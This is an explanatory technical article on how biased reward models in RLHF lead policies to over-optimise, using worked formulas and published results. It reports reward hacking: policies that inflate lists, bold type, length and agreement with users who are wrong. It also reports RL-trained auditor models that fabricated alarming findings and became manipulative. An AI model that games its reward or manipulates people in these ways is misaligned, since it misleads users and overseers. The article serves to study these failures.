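# Over-optimisation of a biased reward model

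## What is a reward model, and when is it biased?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, an estimate of how good the response is. Developers use it in place of human judges when training language models, because training requires grades for far more responses than people could read. A reward model is biased if it consistently scores one recognisable kind of response too high or too low. A language model trained to earn high scores can then learn to favour or avoid that kind of response.

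A reward model might add half a point to any answer containing a bulleted list, whether or not the list helps. This example is simplified, but similar biases do occur. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) notes that language models acting as judges pick list-formatted answers disproportionately often. Whether half a point is a lot depends on what a point means, which follows from how developers build the reward model.

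### From comparisons to scores

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known when OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT. It starts from a language model that has already learned from a large body of text and then from example answers to instructions. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method became the template, used roughly 10,000 example answers, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026).

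Next, people compare. A person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, which is often much easier than writing an ideal answer, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in a statistical survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their running example asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma"; another names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source. The person picks the longer answer. The dataset keeps the choice and loses the reason, so nothing in this one record settles whether the correct name, the caveat or the length won it. (That gap is one of the ways biases get into a reward model.)

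To build the reward model itself, developers take a language model, replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, and adjust the network until its scores predict the recorded choices. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The chance that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

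$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

The right-hand side depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give a 50 per cent chance, a one-point lead gives 73 per cent, and a two-point lead gives 88 per cent. Fitting the network means choosing the parameters that give the highest probability to the choices people made.

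Because of the extra half point for bullets, the biased reward model predicts that 62 per cent of people will choose a bulleted answer over an equally good one without bullets. The correct figure is 50 per cent.

### Training against the scores

The last stage trains the language model, now called the *policy* and treated as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters so that responses with above-average scores become more likely. This repeats over many batches of prompts, and no person needs to read the responses.

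Developers rarely let the policy chase the score alone. They keep a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, the *reference policy* $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and charge the policy $\pi$ for moving away from it. The standard objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

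The left-hand term is the average score of the policy's own responses. The other term is the KL penalty, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to its starting point. Liu and colleagues explain that without this penalty, a policy trained on an imperfect reward model may drift far from its start and exploit the reward model's weaknesses. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, add that the penalty keeps responses varied and within the range where the reward model is accurate.

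The distance in that penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_{y}\pi(y\mid x)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat. Suppose that for some prompt the reference policy gives a bulleted answer 20 per cent of the time and a plain one 80 per cent, and that after training the shares are 60 and 40. If nothing else about the answers has changed, there are only two outcomes to add up:

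$$0.6\,\ln\frac{0.6}{0.2}+0.4\,\ln\frac{0.4}{0.8}\approx 0.66-0.28=0.38 \text{ nats}$$

A policy that still uses lists 20 per cent of the time has a divergence of zero, and one that always uses them has a divergence of $\ln 5$, about 1.61. The measure is not symmetric, so some people avoid calling it a distance. Swapping the two policies in the example gives 0.33. In the direction used here, the divergence grows most when a policy favours responses that the reference policy would hardly ever give. Making a one-in-a-thousand trait universal produces a divergence of 6.9 nats. Using more bulleted lists adds little because the reference policy already produces them now and then.

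With the extra half point for lists, going from 20 to 60 per cent lists raises the average score by 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 points, even if the answers get no better. At $\beta = 1$, the penalty for this change is 0.38, which exceeds the gain. At $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty is only 0.038, about a fifth of the gain. The reward model is the same in both cases. The exact formula for the policy that maximises the objective divides the score by $\beta$ inside an exponential, so small scoring errors can have large effects when the penalty is weak. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that mistakes in combining people's preferences can likewise look minor during reward model training, and that policy optimisation can then magnify them.

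### Which errors matter

Reward models make errors all the time, and most of the confusion about bias comes from treating the errors alike.

An error that shifts the reward model's scores for all responses to a prompt by the same amount, called a *uniform shift* here, is harmless for practical purposes. Suppose the model scores every response to a given prompt three points too high. The differences between responses stay the same, so the Bradley-Terry probabilities do too. Every possible policy gains the same three points in the training objective, so the best policy is still the best. The shift can also vary between prompts, such as three points on one and minus ten on another. Rafailov and colleagues state that reward functions imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy if they differ only by a shift that depends only on the prompt. A raw score of, say, 4.2 therefore has no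 meaning by itself, and comparing raw scores across prompts is risky.

Random error changes the differences between scores, but in no consistent direction. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of automatic graders, defines an error as random if, given the grade the response deserved, neither the prompt nor the response helps predict it. An error is systematic if it depends on some property of the response, such as its format or a keyword. This definition needs some care with reward models, because most give the same text the same score every time. Their errors count as random when no trait of the response predicts them. For example, if one bulleted answer scores half a point too high and the next half a point too low, a policy that writes more lists gains nothing on average. It may still get a lucky score on a particular answer, but it has no rule to apply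 to the next prompt.

The subject here is the remaining case, a constant added to one kind of response. Write $r^*$ for the *true reward*, the quantity the designers would like to maximise and can only approximate. The reward model with the list bias computes

$$r(x,y)=r^*(x,y)+b\cdot\mathbf{1}[\,y \text{ contains a bulleted list}\,],\qquad b=0.5$$

where the bracketed term is 1 if the answer has a list and 0 if it does not. The constant $b$ is an *offset*, the simplest form a bias can take, and bulleted lists are the *favoured behaviour*. Unlike a uniform shift, the offset survives the subtraction whenever one answer has a list and the other does not. Unlike random error, it points the same way every time. More data from the same reward model will not wash it out: *On Training in Imagination* (2026) contains a proof, for the basic training algorithm REINFORCE, that averaging over more samples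 makes each update less noisy but does not remove the error that a biased reward puts into it.

People may really like lists, so the bias is the difference between the credit the reward model gives a list and what the list is worth to people. If a list is worth 0.2 points to them on average and the reward model gives it 0.7, the bias is 0.5. A reward model that gave lists no credit would be biased in the other direction. Whether a constant counts as an offset or a uniform shift depends on the prompt. The offset matters only when the policy can choose between a list and another format. If someone asks for a shopping list, practically every response is a list, so they all get the extra 0.5 and it cancels out.

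Real biases are more complicated than a constant offset. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, study the gap between a reward model's score for an answer formatted in Markdown (the markup that produces bullets, headings and bold type) and its score for the same words in plain text. They write the gap as a function of the prompt, so the offset $b$ can at best summarise it. On a benchmark of right and wrong answers, they report that one public reward model, built for the Tülu 3 language model, picked the right answer 73.8 per cent of the time when both answers had the same formatting. That rose to 91.9 per cent when the right answer was better formatted, and fell to 33.9 per cent, well below chance, when the wrong answer was better formatted.

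### Why a bias can pass a ranking test and still spoil training

Those numbers come from pairs that the benchmark's designers chose to expose the problem. On ordinary pairs, the same kind of bias can have almost no effect. Suppose that one answer in five has a list, that true quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point and is unrelated to lists, and that people choose as Bradley-Terry predicts. In 68 per cent of random pairs of answers to the same prompt, both have a list or neither does, so the half point that the reward model adds for a list makes no difference. In the rest, it reverses the order only when the plain answer is better by less than half a point, which happens in about 4 per cent of all pairs. People are almost evenly split on these pairs, so the reward model's agreement with human choices drops by only about half a percentage point, which few developers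 would notice.

The Tülu reward model shows a milder version of this. Averaged over all three formatting conditions, it was right 66.5 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 70 per cent for the five other reward models that Sun and colleagues tested. Formatting could reverse its judgements, but the average alone would suggest only that it was a slightly weaker model.

Training differs from a ranking test because the policy produces the responses. The share of answers with lists is fixed at one in five in the ranking test, but the training algorithm can change it easily. Adding bullets requires no extra knowledge and raises the score on nearly every prompt, while making an answer half a point better in substance may require knowledge the policy does not have. Near-ties, which were rare in the ranking test, therefore become routine. For each question, the policy could give about the same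 content in prose or in bullets, and the reward model scores the bullets higher each time.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analyse this more formally in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. Ranking accuracy, the standard measure of reward models, counts every wrongly ordered pair equally. In a simplified mathematical model of training, they prove that an error on responses the starting policy almost never gives has a negligible effect over a limited stretch of training. An error is also usually harmless if the response still scores below the policy's initial average. Adding half a point to a hopeless answer with bullets therefore does little damage, but adding it to decent answers of a kind the policy already gives one time in five is among the errors most likely to do damage.

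*Over-optimisation* means optimising the reward model past the point where the true reward stops rising and begins to fall. With the list bias, the policy might start by learning to answer the question the user asked and to use lists for things like recipes, which raises both the score and the true reward. After a while, most of the real improvements within reach are used up, but the policy can still gain half a point by turning any remaining prose answer into a list. The recipes stay good, but a condolence letter now comes out in bullets, which raises its score even though any reader would say it got worse. A fixed half-point bias limits the damage, because a bulleted answer can outscore a plain one only if it is less than half a point worse. If the reward model instead raised the score for every bullet, there would be no such limit.

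Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting, which it resembles. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples and does badly on new ones by the same measure. An over-optimised policy still scores well on new prompts, but the reward model scoring them is faulty, so testing on new prompts with the same reward model will not reveal the problem. The same is true when rule-based checks or another language model's grades replace the reward model, as they now do in much of the training for mathematics, code and open-ended writing. Gupta and Joshi, for example, cite language-model judges that approved a response consisting of a single colon.

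## How do systematic biases get into a reward model?

A reward model can learn a bias because the people who label its training data favour the wrong answers, because a harmless trait often appears in good answers, or because the favoured behaviour is never a mistake in the training task. A single bias can have several of these causes.

### Labellers who prefer the wrong answer

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and adds that they think it does. One response agrees, and another explains that muscle does not turn into fat. If labellers tend to pick the agreeable response, a reward model trained on their choices will score agreement too highly. A policy trained on those scores can then become more *sycophantic*, meaning that it endorses what users believe even when they are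 wrong.

How far do the labellers' choices have to lean for this to happen? The answer depends on *mixed pairs*, in which one response has the trait (here, agreeing with the user) and the other lacks it. Comparing two agreeing responses reveals nothing direct about how agreement fares against correction. For each mixed pair, take the probability that labellers choose the response with the trait, and convert it to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. The *mixed-pair bias statistic* is the average:

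$$B(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_0}\left[\ln\frac{P(y_1\succ y_0\mid x)}{1-P(y_1\succ y_0\mid x)}\right]$$

Here $y_1$ is a random response with the trait and $y_0$ a random response without it, both from the reference policy. Taking log-odds inverts the Bradley-Terry formula, converting a probability of winning into the score lead that would produce it. A 50 per cent chance of winning gives 0, a 60 per cent chance gives 0.41, and a 10 per cent chance gives −2.2.

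Theorem 4 in the paper connects this statistic to the *reward tilt*, which is the reward model's average score for responses with the trait minus its average for responses without it, on the same prompt. The theorem assumes unlimited data, a reward model that can give any response any score, and labellers whose choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula for some set of scores. Under those conditions, the trained reward model predicts every choice probability correctly, so the score difference in each pair equals that pair's log-odds. Averaging over the mixed pairs shows that the tilt equals $B$, so the tilt is positive exactly when $B$ is. On a prompt where the user is wrong, a positive tilt towards agreement is a bias.

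$B$ can be negative even when agreement wins most of its comparisons. Suppose that nine in ten agreeing responses beat a correction 60 per cent of the time, and that the tenth endorses something so dangerous that it wins only 1 per cent of the time. Agreement then wins 54 per cent of mixed comparisons, but the average log-odds is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.6, or about −0.09. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen however close to 100 per cent the overall win rate is. Likewise, a trait can lose most comparisons and still have positive average log-odds because of a few lopsided wins. Counting wins is therefore not a safe way to check preference data for bias.

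Real labellers do not fit the formula exactly. Their preferences can even run in a circle, which no set of scores can reproduce. One example in the paper has four responses, among which *d* usually beats *c*, *c* usually beats *b*, and *b* almost always beats *d*. The statistic comes out at 0.32, yet the best-fitting reward model has a tilt of −0.07. Theorem 5 limits how far such a mismatch can go. Let $\varepsilon$ be the reward model's average error in predicting the outcome of mixed pairs, and suppose that all the probabilities, real and predicted, lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. Then

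$$\text{reward tilt}\;\geq\; B(x)-\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

If the probabilities lie between 10 and 90 per cent and the average error is two percentage points, the subtracted term is 0.02/0.09, or 0.22. The theorem then guarantees a positive tilt only if the labellers favour agreement more strongly than they would if it won a steady 55 to 56 per cent of comparisons.

Tilts towards agreement are common. Shapira and colleagues took prompts in which a user pushes a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with three public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. The two kinds of response were produced with different instructions, so some of the gap may come from a more encouraging style in the agreeing ones. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After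 Another*, kept only the questions that a reward model got right when the user offered no opinion. When the user then suggested a wrong answer, the five reward models they tested favoured the user's answer on between 24 and 63 per cent of those questions. Both results are what one would expect if labellers like agreement, but neither experiment traces the tilt to particular labellers.

Labellers may prefer agreement because it seems kinder or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes matter much, the bias should be worst when people label answers to their own prompts, because whoever wrote a mistaken prompt is the person most likely to believe the mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but do not test, that this kind of labelling produces more sycophantic reward models than independent labelling does. They also point out that covering both sides of every debate would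 not remove the bias, because answers would still earn credit for agreeing with whoever is asking.

### Traits that accompany good answers

A reward model can also pick up a bias from labellers whose judgement is perfect. Suppose labellers care only about whether an answer is right, and choose at random when both answers are right or both are wrong. If 60 per cent of answers with lists are right and 40 per cent of plain answers are, lists will win 60 per cent of their comparisons with plain answers. A reward model that cannot tell which answers are right on these questions predicts the labellers' choices best by giving lists an extra 0.41 points. But the lists did not make those answers right, so a policy can gain the 0.41 points by reformatting a wrong answer as a list.

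Preference data contains many patterns that could work this way. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) counted formats in about 50,000 comparisons from LMSYS Arena, a site where users vote on answers to their own prompts. Lists appeared in 39 per cent of the preferred answers and 32 per cent of the others, while bold type appeared in 7.6 per cent of the preferred answers and 4.5 per cent of the others. The gap for bold type was much wider on the AlpacaEval benchmark, where GPT-4 was the judge, at 43 per cent against 17. These counts don't show whether judges liked bold type itself or the kinds of answers it tends to appear in.

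Zhang and colleagues also deliberately introduced a bias into the training data. They started with 71,600 pairs of answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset scored by GPT-4, choosing pairs whose scores differed by more than one point. For the baseline, they deleted every sample containing the format under study. They then took new responses that contained the format, made copies with it removed, and labelled the formatted versions as preferred. They added a few of these pairs to the base data and trained a reward model from Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta. They tested it on 200 pairs that differed only in the format, where an unbiased reward model should pick each version about half the time.

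| Biased pairs, relative to the base data | Bold version wins | List version wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The 0.7 per cent in the last row is at most about 500 pairs. So few were probably enough partly because the samples with lists or bold type had been removed, so nothing in the base data counteracted them. The experiment shows that a few hundred pairs can create a preference when the rest of the data contains no evidence either way. They might have much less effect among thousands of ordinary examples of good and bad lists.

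Policies then exploited the planted biases. Zhang and colleagues started from a model that used bold type in 0.4 per cent of its responses and lists in 27 per cent, and trained it against a reward model with both biases. Under PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, bold type rose to 22.7 per cent and lists to 46.9 per cent. They also tried DPO, which trains the policy directly on pairs of better and worse responses. A single round on responses from the starting model gave 4.2 per cent for bold type and 44.8 per cent for lists, and repeated rounds on fresh responses gave 26.9 and 55.6 per cent. Heavy use of bold type also appeared without planted pairs. For comparison, the paper lists a policy that another team had trained from the same starting model with a reward model based on ordinary preference data, which used bold type in 41.5 per cent of its responses.

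Of these biases, the one towards longer answers has the longest history. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined three preference datasets in which the longer answer was preferred only 56 to 63 per cent of the time. Reward models trained on this data favoured length much more strongly, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.72 between score and length among answers to the same prompt. Most of the training pairs were difficult, and the reward models scored the two answers almost equally. Their confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favoured the longer answer. On one dataset, WebGPT, 98 per cent of the reward that a policy gained in training came from longer answers. Labellers may have contributed too. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people who find a complex answer hard to judge may take its length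 as a sign of thoroughness.

Length bias varies more among current reward models. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, where a correct answer can be padded without becoming wrong. They measured how often each model ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one, first with a correct answer of about 170 words and then with a wordier version of about 480. All five showed a length bias. The oldest favoured the wordy version, as the reward models of 2023 did. Several newer ones penalised it so heavily that they ranked short wrong answers above long correct ones. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and had apparently overcorrected.

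Reward models also favour a confident tone. All five models usually scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it began with an admission of doubt, and their accuracy fell by 22.6 per cent on average when only the correct answer carried the admission. For a range of such surface traits, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* reports an average correlation of +0.36 with the preferences of trained models and −0.12 with those of people, so on balance the models rewarded traits that people slightly disliked.

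Some biases come from the language model that a reward model is built from, so they are present before it trains on any comparisons. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used reward models to score one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models based on Google's Gemma ranked words like "love" and "friends" higher than those based on Llama did, while the Llama group favoured words like "success". One developer had trained a Gemma version and a Llama version on the same preference data, yet the Gemma version gave its top scores to variations of "Love" and the Llama version to variations of "Freedom". The underlying language models differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave to such words. Such an inherited bias may be why Zhang's baseline reward model still slightly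 favoured bold type after every bold example had been removed from its data, although 57.5 per cent on 200 pairs is only just outside the range of chance.

### Tasks in which the favoured behaviour is never wrong

A reward can be biased even if developers collect no preferences. Shapira and colleagues regard bias in a rule-based checker as a specification failure, since a correct checker would distinguish good outcomes from bad ones. Written rubrics can fail in a similar way. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a case in which criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2 per cent of the weight. Longer answers met more of these criteria, and the policy's answers grew longer.

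Anthropic found a more striking example while training *auditors*, language models that question another model (the target) at length to uncover concerning behaviour. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) started with Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller models, and tried two rewards that graded each investigation separately. The first scored how concerning the findings were, using a measure adapted from the open-source auditing tool Petri, and its targets were ordinary production models. The second was binary, and its targets had a hidden behaviour planted in their instructions.

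Both rewards failed because the auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions they had not established. The auditor trained on the concerningness score began pressing targets for confessions, and many of its investigations broke down. The one trained on the binary reward became aggressive and manipulative.

The concerningness score has an obvious flaw, which is that it rewards alarm whether or not the alarm is justified. The binary reward has a less obvious one. Every target in that set-up had something to hide, so an auditor that always announced a discovery would never encounter a case where that was a mistake.

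Rosu and Wang then switched to a pairwise reward, in which a judge compares two investigations of the same target in the same scenario. This should cancel whatever makes one target look more alarming than another, much as a uniform shift cancels between two responses to the same prompt. The pairwise reward worked better, but to keep false alarms rare, they also had to mix in targets with nothing to find. An invented discovery on such a target is wrong, so the judge can mark it down.

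In the best version, these harmless targets made up half of each training batch. The auditor's score for avoiding false positives stayed at 99.6 per cent, and its audit quality reached 72.7, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6. The realism score of its investigations also rose from 4.6 to 14.0, compared with 13.1 for Opus, although the reward did not target realism separately. The skill transferred to harder targets whose hidden behaviour came from fine-tuning, which suggests the auditor had learned more than the quirks of its training set-up.

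### Why more data of the same kind does not help

In the earlier example, lists win 60 per cent of their comparisons only because they tend to accompany right answers. With 100 comparisons between listed and plain answers, the estimated credit for a list has a random error of about 0.2 points in either direction. With 10,000 comparisons, the error shrinks to 0.02. But however much data is added, the estimate still settles on 0.41, when the right figure is zero because the people in the example give lists no weight.

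Labellers who like agreement also introduce a bias that collecting more of their labels would not remove. Theorems 4 and 5 assume unlimited data, so the bias they describe is what remains after random error has gone. Similarly, if every target an auditor investigates has a planted behaviour, raising the alarm is always correct, so even a million such targets would not correct a tendency to raise it too readily.

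Biases from correlation are a partial exception. A reward model that could recognise right answers would not need lists as a clue, and more data might help it learn to recognise them. The evidence so far is not very encouraging. Christian and colleagues trained reward models on varying sources and amounts of preference data, and describe the leanings inherited from the base model as "surprisingly durable". *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that adding uncurated preference data brought minimal gains in its reward models' performance, while adding curated data kept improving it. The paper measured overall performance, so this is only indirect evidence about bias.

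Changing the data is more promising than adding to it, but it doesn't always work well either. Singhal and colleagues rebalanced their three datasets so that longer answers were preferred no more often than shorter ones. On two of them, the correlation between score and length almost disappeared, but on one of those two, WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6 per cent, little better than chance. On the third, a set of synthetic conversations, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

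## How far does a fixed offset move the policy as the KL penalty weakens?

The same half-point offset can leave a policy almost unchanged or completely dominate its behaviour, depending on $\beta$. We can calculate the effect exactly for an idealised policy, because the training objective has a single best solution with a simple formula.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a given prompt $x$, the policy that maximises the average score minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence is

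$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z_\beta(x)},\qquad Z_\beta(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

To get this policy, multiply each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then divide everything by $Z_\beta$ so that the probabilities add up to one.

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. Taking logarithms of the formula and rearranging gives $r=\beta\ln(\pi_\beta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta\ln Z_\beta$. Substitute this for $r$ in the objective of any policy $\pi$, and the reference policy cancels:

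$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta\ln Z_\beta-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta)$$

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The KL divergence in the second is never negative, and it is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi_\beta$. So $\pi_\beta$ is the unique best policy, and any other policy's objective is lower by $\beta$ times its KL divergence from $\pi_\beta$.

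For a language model, $Z_\beta$ is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute. Luckily it drops out when we compare two responses to the same prompt:

$$\frac{\pi_\beta(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_\beta(y_2\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\;e^{(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))/\beta}$$

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a paper on image generators, uses this ratio to explain why a policy can earn high scores with bad images. If two images are equally likely at the start and the reward model ranks the worse one higher, the optimal policy produces the worse one more often, by a factor that depends on the difference in scores divided by $\beta$.

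### What an offset does to the odds

Now suppose the reward model adds an offset $b$ to every answer with a list. Each of those answers gains a factor of $e^{b/\beta}$, and the plain answers gain nothing. The odds of a list (the chance of a list divided by the chance of a plain answer) are therefore

$$\text{odds with the offset}=e^{b/\beta}\times\text{odds without it}$$

This is exact, whatever the true rewards are. "Without it" means after the same training with an unbiased reward model, and that training might itself make lists more or less common.

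The simplest case is a prompt where lists and plain answers are equally good, in the sense that their true rewards have the same distribution. Unbiased training would then leave the share of lists at the reference policy's 20 per cent, which is odds of 0.25. With the half-point offset from the earlier examples, the best policy uses lists this often:

| $\beta$ | Odds multiplied by | Share of answers with a list |
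|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 40% |
| 0.25 | 7.4 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 97% |
| 0.05 | 22,026 | 99.98% |

Halving $\beta$ squares the multiplier, so the policy moves from a mild preference to a near-universal habit over a narrow range of $\beta$.

The $\beta$ at which a fixed offset makes a trait common falls slowly as the trait becomes rarer in the reference policy. If the trait appears in one of every thousand reference responses, a half-point offset raises it to half of all responses at $\beta=0.5/\ln 999$, or about 0.072. If the trait is a thousand times rarer, appearing once in a million responses, the required $\beta$ is only halved, to about 0.036.

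### A penalty is weak only relative to the scores

Multiplying every score by a constant $c$ has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $c$:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[c\,r]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=c\left(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\frac{\beta}{c}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\right)$$

The factor outside the brackets doesn't affect which policy is best, so doubling the scores at $\beta=0.1$ gives the same policy as leaving them alone at $\beta=0.05$. A value of $\beta$ therefore means little without the scale of the rewards, and the effect of an offset $b$ depends on $b/\beta$.

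The Bradley-Terry formula gives a reward model's scores a natural scale, but training algorithms often rescale them. GRPO, a popular reinforcement-learning algorithm, draws a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each response's score, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation can greatly enlarge a small offset. Suppose that the answers in a group are equally good and differ only in whether they have a list. Their scores take two values that are $b$ apart, and if a share $p$ of the answers have lists, the standard deviation is $b\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Division makes the gap $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 2.5 when a fifth of the answers have lists and is never less than 2. This gap doesn't depend on $b$, so an offset of a thousandth of a point pushes the policy as hard as an offset of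 half a point. In real groups, other differences between the answers add to the spread and weaken this effect. Where quality varies widely, the division can shrink the offset.

Dymetman points out that $\beta$ is also hard to interpret because its effect depends on the reference policy. When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the $\beta$ that gives 90 per cent correct answers is 0.23 if the reference policy is right 10 per cent of the time, and 0.45 if it is right half the time. Dymetman therefore suggests that developers choose the target rate and calculate $\beta$ from it. The same calculation applies to an offset of $b$ between otherwise equal answers, with $\beta$ multiplied by $b$.

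The first application of RLHF to language models avoided the problem of scale differently. Lambert explains in *Lecture 10* of a 2026 course on post-training that the developers set a target for the KL divergence, and a controller raised $\beta$ when the policy had moved too far and lowered it when the policy had not moved far enough. Doubling all the scores would lead the controller to settle on a $\beta$ twice as large, and the policy would end up the same.

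Developers have since gone back to small fixed values or no penalty. Lambert cites open-instruct, a public training codebase that uses $\beta=0.05$, and notes that the recipes for GLM-5 and recent Kimi models omit the penalty. Many recipes without a penalty use rewards that a program can verify, which Lambert considers much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models. With a reward model on the Bradley-Terry scale, though, a half-point offset would multiply the odds of a list by about 22,000 at $\beta=0.05$.

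### An example with three responses

In the table above, lists were no worse than plain answers. To show over-optimisation, we need an example where the reward model favours a worse response. Suppose a user asks for a condolence letter and the policy can give only three responses: a curt note, a warm letter in prose, and a bulleted list of consoling points. The curt note and the list are useless to the user, but the reward model overrates the list by 1.5 points.

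| | Poor (curt note) | Good (warm letter) | Favoured (bulleted list) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| True reward | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward model's score | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |

Only the good response is worth anything, so the average true reward equals the probability of the good response. At $\beta=1$ the three weights are 0.70, $0.29\,e^{1}=0.788$ and $0.01\,e^{1.5}=0.045$. They add up to 1.533, so the good response has a probability of 0.788/1.533, or 0.514. The same calculation for smaller values of $\beta$ gives:

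| $\beta$ | Poor | Good (= true reward) | Favoured | Average score | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.700 | 0.290 | 0.010 | 0.305 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.457 | 0.514 | 0.029 | 0.558 | 0.13 |
| 0.3 | 0.068 | 0.788 | 0.144 | 1.004 | 1.01 |
| 0.15 | 0.002 | 0.508 | 0.491 | 1.244 | 2.19 |
| 0.1 | 0.000 | 0.163 | 0.837 | 1.418 | 3.61 |
| 0.05 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 1.499 | 4.59 |

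The true reward rises from 0.29 to about 0.79 and then falls almost to zero. The reward model's average score rises from each row of the table to the next, so a developer who watched only that score would think the policy was steadily improving.

As $\beta$ falls, a response becomes more likely if its score is above the policy's current average and less likely if it is below. At first the average is 0.3, so the good and the favoured response both become more likely and the poor one becomes less likely. By $\beta\approx0.30$ the poor response has almost no probability left and the average has reached 1, the good response's score. As $\beta$ falls further, the good response is below average and loses probability to the favoured one, even though the reward model still scores it correctly.

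The favoured response overtakes the good one when their weights are equal:

$$0.29\,e^{1/\beta}=0.01\,e^{1.5/\beta}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \beta=\frac{0.5}{\ln 29}\approx 0.15$$

The 0.5 is the favoured response's lead in score, and the 29 is how many times likelier the good response was at the start.

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) studied an earlier model of over-optimisation that also has three options, with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0, but where the error comes from thin data. People compare the first option with the second a thousand times, but with the third only once. The third option has a 0.27 probability of winning that single comparison. If it wins, the reward model that best fits the data gives it an infinite lead, which no finite penalty can offset. In practice, training would stop while the lead was still finite, but the example shows that the policy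 responds to the size of an error, not its cause.

### Offsets smaller than the true difference

If the offset is 0.9 instead of 1.5, the list scores 0.9, the warm letter still scores 1, and the outcome under a weak penalty reverses. The true reward is 0.90 at $\beta=0.3$ and 0.99 at $\beta=0.1$, and it approaches 1 as the penalty goes to zero. The list's probability rises from 1 per cent to a little over 2 per cent while there are still poor responses to displace, then falls.

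As $\beta$ approaches zero, the optimal policy concentrates its probability on the highest-scoring response. A bulleted answer scores highest only if the offset exceeds the best plain answer's true advantage over it. A very weak penalty is therefore harmless on some prompts and harmful on others, even with the same reward model and offset.

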